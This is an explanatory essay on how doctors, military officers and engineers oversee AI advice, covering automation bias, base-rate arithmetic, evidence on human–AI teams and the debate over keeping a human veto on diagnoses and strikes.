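# Fair Use of AI in Medicine, the Military and Engineering

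## What does it mean for a person to decide with AI advice?

Doctors, military officers and engineers increasingly make decisions after seeing the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The system marks a spot on an X-ray, proposes a target or approves a design, and a person then decides what to do. Law and professional custom still treat that decision as the person's own. How much the decision is really theirs depends on practical details, such as how much time they had and what other information they could check.

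Suppose a radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images, is reading mammograms (X-rays of the breast) that software has already checked. On one of them, the software has drawn a box around a pale smudge. The radiologist can call the woman back for more tests or report the scan as normal, and the report carries the radiologist's name either way.

Software gives an officer in a headquarters a list of proposed targets. One entry near the top is a building, with its coordinates and the label "command post". The officer can approve the entry, reject it or send it back to an analyst. The software drew on satellite images and intercepted signals that the officer has not examined.

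A structural engineer has the finished drawings for a footbridge. A checking program has compared each beam and connection with the building code and found no violations, so its advice is an empty list of problems. If the engineer agrees, they will seal the drawings, which means stamping them as a licensed professional who answers for the work, a duty engineers call responsible charge.

These cases are invented, but there is nothing exotic about them.

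### From advice to full automation

The radiologist and the engineer are using a decision support system, which is software that recommends, ranks or flags, and leaves the decision to a person. If the software crashed, they could carry on, but more slowly.

If the officer reads the list and then orders a strike through the ordinary chain of command, the list is decision support as well. If pressing "approve" instead sends the coordinates straight to an armed drone, which then attacks, the officer is a human in the loop, meaning that the system cannot act until a person approves.

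With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Examples from older automation, without AI, include a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles in automatic mode and a control system that adjusts the valves in a chemical plant while an operator follows the readings. With full automation, nobody watches. An implanted defibrillator, another older device, detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock that nobody approves or has time to prevent.

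These arrangements differ in what happens if the person does nothing. A system with a human in the loop takes no action, while a system with a human on the loop goes ahead. A distracted supervisor therefore causes delay in the first case and lets errors through in the second.

People can have more roles than these. At a 2025 seminar described in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg distinguished approval, monitoring and decision support. She then added correcting inaccurate results, using a stop button, and re-examining an outcome after somebody contests it. People may also check every output or only a sample.

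A single system can switch between full automation and decision support from case to case. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which a program produces a set of possible answers with a preset probability of containing the correct one. The program proceeds alone if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. On certain tasks, people chose more accurately when restricted to the set. A hospital that ran such a program would automate the decision for some patients and leave a person to choose among the program's answers for others.

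These labels describe how an organisation has set up a system, but they don't specify what the person in it does. An officer who approves every entry within two seconds is still "in the loop". Campaigners and diplomats who want more human involvement than this in the use of weapons use the phrase "meaningful human control", but they disagree about what it requires.

AI use has grown quickly in all three fields, though the available counts measure different things. In November, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that more than half of US physicians surveyed by Doximity, a company that sells software to them, said they use AI daily. *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (Harvard Medical School, October 2026) covers OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions. Its monthly users rose from 355 in January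 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and 51.9% of their queries concerned clinical decisions. Fewer doctors use AI for diagnosis. The *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (American Medical Association, 2026), conducted at the start of the year, found that 72% of doctors had at least one AI application in their practice but only 17% used one to assist diagnosis. In the US military, the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence data and speeds up targeting, went from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). A month later the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Use in engineering is harder to measure. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick,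 Blandin and Deming) found that 63.1% of US architecture and engineering workers used generative AI (programs that produce text, images or code on request) for their jobs in the first quarter of 2026. The figure was 48.2% a quarter earlier, and the series has fluctuated before. It also doesn't distinguish engineers who draft emails with AI from those who check beams with it. Firms seem to have moved more slowly than their staff. A survey of 1,000 architecture, engineering and construction professionals by the software company Bluebeam put use in operations at 27%, the American Society of Civil Engineers reported in December (ASCE, 2025), and *AI paradox* (Building Design + Construction, 2026) reported that few firms had got far with AI by October 2026.

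### Fair use

Fair use of AI here means that people rely on a system no further than its tested reliability warrants, a named person has real power to decide against its advice, and those harmed by errors can contest them and get redress. This working definition doesn't come from a statute or professional code, and it is unrelated to the copyright doctrine of fair use.

The definition concerns how a person relies on the advice, not the outcome. Suppose the makers of the bridge-checking program tested it only on steel structures, and the footbridge is timber. An engineer who seals the drawings because of that empty list has relied on the program too far, even if the bridge stands. Similarly, if the hospital's booking system sends a call-back letter to every flagged woman before the radiologist has opened the scan, the radiologist has no decision left to make, even though the radiologist's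 name is on the file.

People can't contest an error they don't know about. A woman whose cancer was missed by a clinic can hardly complain about the software's role if nobody tells her it was used. Contesting an error is even harder in war. A family that loses its house to a mistaken strike may never learn that a program proposed their address as a target, and may never find an office that will hear their complaint.

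Doctors seem to care about more than convenience. In the AMA survey, 88% said it was important for a trusted body to validate a tool's safety and efficacy and keep monitoring it. Respondents most often ranked clear liability rules first among seven regulatory actions that would increase their trust in AI.

### What tested reliability means for a single case

It would be convenient if a system's reliability were one number that a reviewer could carry from case to case. It isn't, and a little arithmetic shows why. (The figures are round ones, chosen for ease, and describe no real product.)

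Suppose 1,000 women come for routine screening and 10 of them have breast cancer. The base rate, which is the share of cases examined that have the condition, is 1%. The software flags 9 of the 10 cancers and misses one, which is a false negative. It also flags 99 of the 990 healthy women, or 10%, and these flags are false positives.

Only 9 of the radiologist's 108 flagged scans, or one in twelve, show cancer, even though the software catches 90% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women.

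Suppose a clinic uses the same software for women who have already found a lump, and 200 in every 1,000 of them have cancer. The software flags 180 of those 200, along with 80 of the 800 women without cancer, so about 69% of its 260 flags are right. A flag was probably wrong in the screening programme, but it is probably right in this clinic because more of the women have cancer. A reviewer who knows the software's error rates but not the base rate among their own patients can't tell how likely a flag is to be right.

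Overall accuracy is even less helpful. In the screening example, the software gives the right answer for 900 of 1,000 women. A program that never flagged anyone would be right for 990 but find no cancer.

The engineer has the opposite problem. If 2 connections in 1,000 are dangerously weak, a checking program that approves every connection will be right about 998 of them, so an engineer could use it for years and come to trust it. The officer may be worse off than either, because the base rate is uncertain. A hospital can eventually learn from biopsies and later scans which of its flags were correct, but an army may only ever be able to guess what share of suspected command posts are real, particularly after the buildings have been destroyed.

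These numbers also illustrate two mistakes that researchers group under automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. An error of commission is acting on wrong automated advice, as when the radiologist orders a biopsy for one of the 99 healthy women because of the box on her scan. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as would happen if nobody looked properly at the tenth cancer, which is among the 892 unflagged scans.

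### What a reviewer needs in order to decide

A person can catch such mistakes only if the job allows it. Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be mainly reducing risk, and say a person needs four things to do this: causal power (they can do something that would prevent the harm), epistemic access (they know enough to see the risk and choose that action), self-control (they can decide on the action and carry it out) and fitting intentions (they want to prevent the harm). In a hospital, a military headquarters or a design office, meeting these conditions largely depends on having time, independent information, competence, and the authority to refuse without penalty.

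Time is the easiest to measure and probably the first to be lost. Harper reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during its 2026 campaign against Iran. That is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes around the clock, and a review process would have to keep up with that pace. The average doesn't show how long any one officer had for a particular strike, which depends on how many people shared the work and how much of it they did in advance. Having too little to do can be as bad as having too much, because people lose focus. Sterz and colleagues point out that a job can be so dull that a normal person's attention will inevitably wander.

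Independent information means evidence that bears on the question and does not come from the system under review. The radiologist has the image itself and perhaps the same woman's scans from earlier years. The engineer can calculate the load on the most heavily stressed beam by hand. The officer may have only a summary that the same software assembled from the same data, so rereading it would not provide an independent check.

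To be competent, a reviewer has to know what a tumour or an overloaded joint looks like, and also what the software does, where it tends to fail and how to override it. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to do the job, but many doctors may lack even that. In the AMA survey, 27% of doctors had received no AI training from any source, and of those who had received some, only 11% described it as a lot. Harvard Medical School also reports that clinicians often ask OpenEvidence questions outside their own specialty. They most need help with those questions, but are also least likely to notice a wrong answer to them.

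A person has authority over a decision if they can reject the AI's advice and their rejection takes effect. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence the system, such as a stop button that doesn't work, or a workplace that ignores the reviewer's input by default. Penalties can similarly undermine a real option. A radiologist who must write a paragraph to justify every disagreement with the software, but nothing to justify agreement, is free to disagree but may face that extra work forty times a morning. An officer is in a similar position if their commander counts rejected targets as lost output.

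European law already requires part of this. According to Lauber-Rönsberg's summary in the report by Langer and colleagues, the EU's AI Act says that an organisation using a high-risk AI system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. These requirements do not explicitly include time or independent information, although it is hard to see how the support could be adequate without them.

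Meeting all four needs would still not guarantee good decisions. A reviewer may have everything required but only want to clear the queue, which is why Sterz and colleagues include intentions. They also report critics' objection to human oversight that developers often build these systems to outperform human experts, and then the same experts supervise them. In the evidence they collect, people sometimes catch a machine's errors and sometimes overrule it when it is right.

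Their analysis also affects blame. On their account, someone with power over an outcome, sufficient knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for it, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If they are right, an officer who had four seconds and no independent evidence bears less moral responsibility for the strike than one would assume from the signature, regardless of the officer's legal responsibility.

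## Why keep a person in charge of medical, military and engineering decisions?

People who want a person in charge of these decisions give two kinds of reasons. The first is that people catch the machine's mistakes. The second is that somebody must explain the decision and answer for it afterwards, and that only a moral agent (someone who can tell right from wrong and act accordingly) should decide to kill or operate on someone.

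Progress in AI affects the two reasons differently. If a system becomes more accurate than the people checking it, the first reason weakens and may even count against keeping a person in charge. The second reason doesn't depend on who is more accurate.

### The argument that people catch errors

A human reviewer may know things the system doesn't. A radiologist may remember that a patient had surgery on that breast last year, which would explain a smudge on the scan. An officer may have heard that the unit in a supposed command post moved out on Tuesday. An engineer may know that the client wants to hang a water main under a footbridge, a load missing from the drawings. A reviewer may also notice that a case is unlike anything the system's makers tested. Because a death or a collapse is irreversible, a second look seems worth the small effort.

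Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the aim of human oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (quoted in *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025). In May 2026, however, the BMJ published a warning that the "clinician in the loop" model depends on the fragile assumption that clinicians can look after patients and reliably catch a complex system's errors at the same time.

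There is good evidence that people and machines make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of written cases in which groups of several people and several AI models gave the most reliable diagnoses, because each could make up for the other's failures. But pooling many opinions differs from reviewing one, and a lone reviewer has usually seen the machine's answer before forming their own.

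The evidence on unfamiliar cases is less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a 2021 experiment on three difficult tasks, using examples unlike those the AI had learned from. Human help should be useful in such cases, but people working with the AI did no better than the AI alone. The experiment covered only three tasks and used older systems, so it isn't conclusive, but it is a reason not to assume that human involvement improves decisions in unfamiliar cases.

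Rejecting an AI system's output can cause irreversible harm, just as accepting it can. A doctor who dismisses a correct warning can do as much permanent harm as one who accepts a false alarm.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose the AI gives a wrong answer in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of those wrong answers, but also wrongly overturns a share *f* of the right ones. The errors that remain are *e*(1 − *c*), and the reviewer adds (1 − *e*)*f* new ones, so the final error rate is

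*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Without the reviewer, the error rate would have been *e*. Review therefore helps only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, so the reviewer must correct more errors than they introduce.

Take a system that errs 10% of the time, with a reviewer who catches half of its errors and overturns 2% of its right answers. The final error rate is 6.8%, a clear improvement. Now take a better system that errs 2% of the time. Its reviewer catches 30% of the errors and again overturns 2% of the right answers. The final rate is 3.36%, so the reviewer has made things worse. (Both cases are invented.)

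| Per 10,000 decisions | System that errs 10% of the time | System that errs 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from the AI | 1,000 | 200 |
| Wrong answers the reviewer corrects | 500 | 60 |
| Right answers the reviewer overturns | 180 | 196 |
| Errors after review | 680 | 336 |

Because the better system gets 9,800 answers right and only 200 wrong, a reviewer who overturns 2% of the right answers adds 196 errors. To break even, that reviewer would have to catch 98% of the system's errors. A reviewer who catches only 30% could overturn no more than about one right answer in 160 without making the results worse.

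*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts overrides the same way, though it deals with replacing the majority answer among several AI outputs and involves no human reviewers. It also accounts for overrides that replace one wrong answer with another, which can easily happen when a doctor is choosing among thirty diagnoses. Only overrides that produce the right answer count towards *c*.

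Human reviewers may catch a smaller share of an AI system's errors as the system improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research showing that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, and errors become rarer as accuracy improves. It also cites work by Bastani and Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy. Higher volume adds to the problem because total errors can rise even when the error rate falls. If AI triples the number of applications reaching a review agency and better screening halves the error rate, the agency approves 50% more harmful applications than before. A targeting system could also become more accurate per target and still cause more wrongful strikes by proposing more targets.

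The formula treats all errors as equally bad, though, and they rarely are. Suppose the officer can only reject targets on the list. With the better system, the officer's review prevents 60 wrongful strikes but also rejects 196 real targets. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the review does more harm than good. If a wrongful strike is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a lost target (196 divided by 60), the review is worth having even though it increases the total number of errors. The case for review is even stronger in engineering, because wrongly rejecting a sound beam may lead to an afternoon of recalculation and some extra steel, while approving a weak one can kill people.

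### What happened when researchers tested the combination

Hardly anyone knows *c* and *f* for a real workplace. Researchers more often compare a person alone, an AI alone and the two together. The best-known summary of these comparisons, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It uses Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

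People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone (g = −0.23). The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose among a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain (g = 0.19), but it was based on only 34 results and could be due to chance. Approving a target, a scan or a drawing is a choice among fixed options.

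The result depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (effect size 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People were better than the AI at classifying birds, and together they were right 90% of the time. People were right only 55% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, and together they were right 69% of the time, less often than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues plausibly suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

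Most of these experiments used systems that predate today's generative AI. *Confirmation bias* notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023, a hint that the problem was fading, but the loss has since reappeared. In October, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, synthesised 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI and almost none in the earlier set. People again did better with AI than without it (0.53), but the combination again did worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.35).

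That second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. The results also vary enormously between studies, and AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction, with small human audits. Still, largely new evidence shows the same pattern. In medicine, *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 clinical studies and similarly found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that the two rarely complement each other fully.

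The most serious objection to all this is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Participants typically worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and were not told whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included feedback. When people received both feedback and explanations of the AI's answers, the person and the AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (effect size 0.3). With explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse (−0.31). The first estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero, and none of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so its benefit is promising but unproven. If it holds up, it strengthens the case for keeping radiologists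 in charge more than the case for military officers, who seldom get such feedback.

How people work with AI may matter too. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people who collaborated with AI did better than people working alone. But in a second dataset, where people only received advice, the teams gained nothing on the items the AI got wrong. A queue of recommendations with an "approve" button is much closer to receiving advice than to collaborating.

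### The argument that someone must answer for the decision

Even if a hospital had a system more accurate than its doctors, it would still have reason to let a doctor decide, because clinical responsibility is different from statistical performance. A patient with throat cancer, for example, might accept a shorter life in order to keep their voice. An accuracy score can't settle that choice, so somebody has to ask the patient, explain the options and take responsibility for the plan. A language model can ask and explain, but it can't be held responsible as a doctor can, by being struck off a medical register. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* gives another reason, which is that doctors treat individual patients, and a system with 90% accuracy will still harm some of them. This argument is weak on its own, since a doctor with 85% accuracy will harm more.

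Philosophers have made this argument most forcefully about weapons. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argues that if an autonomous weapon committed an atrocity, it would be unfair to hold the programmer, the commander or the machine responsible. He thinks waging war justly requires that someone can fairly be held responsible, so he concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) bases a later argument on respect rather than on whether anyone can be blamed. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets. Drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, Sparrow argues that this rule both limits deaths and expresses a kind of respect that people owe each other even while fighting. In his view, a machine that selects its own victims can't show that respect, so using one fails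 to acknowledge the enemy's humanity.

Sparrow concedes that the strong version of the argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is just the means by which a commander kills, whether using it is disrespectful depends largely on convention. Sparrow thinks that convention is still enough to justify a ban. A published response, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the contrast between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory and argues that using autonomous weapons would be compatible with respect if they killed fewer civilians. This objection seems right about the strong version, because an artillery shell shows its victims no more respect than a robot does. It does less damage to the weaker version, which rests on convention, although that version would no longer hold if the convention changed.

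People accept some machines that make life-and-death decisions. Hardly anyone thinks a doctor should approve each shock from an implanted defibrillator. The patient agreed to the device, a doctor chose the settings and a manufacturer answers for faults. In this case, people are accountable for the decision to install the machine. Supporters and opponents of a human veto probably disagree most about whether that kind of accountability would be enough for a diagnosis or an air strike.

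### The case for moving control to the design stage

The opponents' best argument is that a veto can cause deaths. In August, Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist, and three co-authors published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* in the medical journal *JAMA*. They argue that AI alone is likely to give better care than doctors, with or without AI, in cognitive tasks such as diagnosis and choosing tests, and that once it does, people kept in the loop to correct its errors are likely to make its performance worse. In terms of the formula, *e* becomes small while *f* stays high. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), an account of the essay in Medical Economics, attributes part of this effect to algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice because it comes from a machine. Emanuel and his co-authors say this aversion is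 strongest among highly trained experts. If they are right, some patients will die because a doctor overrode a correct diagnosis.

They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of them also have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs the company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has investments in it and in OpenAI.

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, makes the military version of the argument in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy. He imagines that intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. When soldiers see a white van, they must use its movement, timing and distance from known threats to judge whether it is carrying explosives. Santoro argues that if those cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If the soldier is instead relying on intuition under stress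 and fatigue, that is a poor basis for killing anyone. And if the situation is too new for the model, there is little reason to expect a person to do better with only seconds to decide.

There is still a trade-off between missing real threats and attacking harmless vans, which Santoro calls a design choice. Suppose, for illustration, that attacking a harmless van is 19 times as bad as letting a dangerous one pass. The system should then fire only if it is more than 95% sure the van is dangerous, because at exactly 95% the two risks balance (5 × 19 = 95 × 1). Someone has to choose how much worse one mistake is than the other, and it shouldn't be a frightened soldier at a checkpoint.

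Santoro proposes that commanders settle such trade-offs in advance, in line with military doctrine and law. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, such as a drift in the pattern of attacks, instead of second-guessing individual decisions. Responsibility would extend to the people who designed, bought and deployed the system. Military law's existing distinctions between honest mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing would apply to each of them.

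In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when the situation is unclear. It feels no anger or fear. It also needn't share the human tendency to ignore evidence that contradicts expectations, which Arkin connects with the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Arkin adds that if such machines did spare civilians, using them might become a moral duty.

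Arkin qualifies this claim more than critics sometimes suggest. Arkin considers the goal attainable "but not soon and not easily", and holds that a human must always bear responsibility. Arkin also supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards, and later recommended such weapons only for specialised missions, such as guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone, and for high-intensity wars between states.

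### How far the case for design goes

The medical argument depends on AI being better at what matters to patients, and the evidence for that is weaker than the test scores suggest. Replying to the *JAMA* essay in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji points out that most of the studies measure steps in care, such as gathering information or following guidelines, and that improving a step doesn't always help the patient. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, for example, AI support improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't change how often treatment failed. The American Medical Association released a framework the same month that keeps doctors central to care, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). The framework is a statement of principle from the profession concerned and doesn't answer the claim about errors.

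Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher whose talk appears in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, proposes a middle course between a doctor's veto on every case and no doctor at all. The AI would read the cases on which it is confident, and clinicians would read the rest. This is also control by design, since somebody must decide beforehand what counts as confident. In a 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although they caution that this doesn't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

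Santoro's argument is strong when a person has seconds to decide and knows nothing that the system doesn't, but many targeting decisions aren't like that. An officer in a headquarters may have an hour, and might learn by phoning someone nearby that a command post has become a clinic, which a threshold chosen last year wouldn't reveal. A 95% threshold is also safe only if the system is right 95 times in 100 when it reports that confidence, which is hard to check in war. Watching for drift is itself a long wait for a rare event, which people do badly.

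Sparrow disagrees with Arkin and argues that telling a lawful target from an unlawful one takes much more than good sensors. A weapon alone doesn't identify a lawful target, since men in some places carry rifles as a matter of honour and a tank may be a decommissioned one in a playground. Sparrow concedes that the problem gets much easier in restricted settings and that none of the usual objections rules out autonomous weapons there. But he rejects "better than human soldiers" as a sufficient standard, because it would be sufficient only if outcomes were all that mattered.

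Some people who distrust AI also want to shift control away from individual reviewers. Kandikatla and Radeljić quote the scholar Ben Green, who argues that people can't perform the oversight that policies require, so these policies legitimize faulty systems. Green would make institutions responsible for oversight instead. His argument is a problem for anyone who defends the reviewer's veto as a source of accountability, because a signature alone provides little accountability.

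### The strongest argument in each field

In medicine, the strongest argument for keeping a person in charge is, for now, that they can catch the AI's errors. Hospitals can test this argument task by task, and it may hold for only some tasks. Where the AI does better alone, patients will still need someone to discuss their wishes with them and take responsibility for their care, but that doesn't require giving a doctor a veto over every scan.

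In war, the argument that a person should answer for the act matters more. Armies can seldom measure how many errors their reviewers catch, so neither side of the debate can prove much about accuracy. The people under attack also did not consent, unlike the patient with the defibrillator. The much greater harm of a wrongful strike is another reason to let an officer refuse. The case for keeping a person in charge is weakest for the ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles, because there is no time to think and the target is a machine.

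In engineering, catching errors is again the stronger argument, and it is more convincing than in medicine because the engineer usually has days, can check the critical beam by hand and can change the drawings cheaply until construction begins. Engineers do leave some decisions entirely to machines. An opinion piece, KevinMD's *AI in medicine vs aviation why the autopilot metaphor fails* (2026), credits the success of autoland, the system that lands airliners automatically, to tight regulation, standardised aircraft and decades of accident investigation. A footbridge is usually a one-off, so a checking program that has never been used on its particular combination of timber, soil and water main has no comparable record to support it.

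## Why do people accept wrong advice from machines?

People usually accept a machine's wrong advice because its earlier advice was right. A reviewer who handles 50 cases a day with a system that makes one error in every 1,000 cases will encounter an error, on average, once every 20 working days.

Suppose a reviewer receives 50 answers a day from a machine that gets one in 1,000 wrong. In the first week, the reviewer checks every answer and finds no errors. At two minutes a check, this takes 100 minutes a day, or about 33 hours for each error found. Other work is waiting, so the reviewer cuts each check to one minute, then to a glance, and spends the time saved on harder cases. When an error finally appears, it looks much like the correct answers, and the reviewer approves it.

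The wait for an error can be far longer than 20 days. If errors fall at random, about one reviewer in 20 will go 60 working days without meeting one. A reviewer may also miss an error and never find out. The error then feels like another correct answer, and the reviewer's trust grows. Researchers call it automation complacency when a person checks a system too little because it is usually right.

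Accepting advice that turns out to be wrong is sometimes sensible. In the breast-screening example, only about 0.1% of the unflagged women had cancer, so a radiologist could sensibly spend less time on their scans. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that when people miss something an alerting tool didn't flag, the cause may often be a complex decision under uncertainty, even though complacency often seems the natural explanation. How someone uses the tool depends on the case, their own skill and the tool's design.

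### The flight-simulator experiments

Much of the early research on these errors comes from aviation, and it used automation far simpler than today's AI. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist recommended shutting down the wrong engine, and 75% of the pilots did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the recommendation. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

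In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which they could make errors of both omission and commission. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the more experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a test of whether people would have missed the same problems without any automation. In a simplified simulator, 80 students each used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a set of gauges and a map, for a little over an hour in total. They had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point, which happened 100 times. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka warned them that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right.

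The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed the recommendation 3.92 times on average. Nearly a quarter followed it all six times. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall (about 89 out of 100, compared with 84), because the aid was right about the other 88.

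These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. But those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. People can evidently know that a system is fallible and still rely on it to monitor events for them. In a second experiment, pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone.

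### Attention and vigilance

In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced both complacency and automation bias to attention. People have limited attention and direct it to whatever seems to need it most. If they trust a system too much, they give less attention to its output and the raw information behind it, and more to their other tasks. They may then miss a problem the system hasn't reported, or accept a wrong recommendation without checking it against other information. In Skitka's simulator, the joystick task needed constant attention, while the gauges needed it only occasionally.

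Competing tasks can't be the whole explanation, though. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found automation bias even in people who had only one task.

Attention also fades when there is little to do but watch. In an experiment from the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed more of these jumps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement and still disagree about its cause. Some think sustained watching is exhausting, and others think it is so monotonous that the mind wanders. People who hardly ever see a signal may also become less willing to report one when they are unsure.

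The students without the aid sat through the same hour and missed almost nothing, so boredom alone doesn't explain Skitka's results. These students had to keep looking at the gauges because nothing else would alert them.

### What makes people defer more

Parasuraman and Manzey list workload among the conditions that affect automation bias, and report that the bias is greater when a system recommends a specific action than when it only helps with the analysis. More recent experiments add details about effort, difficulty and attitude.

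In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. An AI had supposedly extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them themselves so that they could control the errors. Each participant saw ten tables, but only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those had wrong figures. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment in its discussion of automation bias.

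Some participants, chosen at random, had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This small amount of extra work led them to accept more wrong figures but also to reject fewer right ones, so accuracy didn't fall (68% with the extra work, 66% without). Participants most often missed errors that were hard to verify. They caught 82% of simple slips such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise.

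A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, and neither did whether the first three AI figures were all right or all wrong. The second result counts against the idea that people learn to trust a system from its record, although three tables is a very short record.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of the participants at least a week earlier. Those who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong figures, while sceptics were more accurate overall but also rejected more right figures. Researchers can't assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics may have differed in other ways too. Shaw and Nave report a similar pattern in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. People who trusted AI more deferred to it more often, which Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender". PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive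 surrender, study finds* reports that people in their experiments were right about 46% of the time without AI, 71% with correct AI advice and 31% with wrong advice.

Unlike Skitka's monitoring aid, a chatbot offers a fluent answer to almost any question. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how this affects doubt in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, because their chatbot nearly always got these wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult the chatbot. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence ratings rose from 30 to 76. Paying people for right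 answers and charging them for wrong ones made them consult the AI less, but they still declined far less often than people without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that accepting the advice can't be sensible delegation, because it was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and anyone whose chatbot had been right about other things might reasonably have relied on it. The worrying part is that people stop saying "I don't know". A junior engineer who is unsure about a joint would normally ask a colleague, but may not if an answer is already on the screen.

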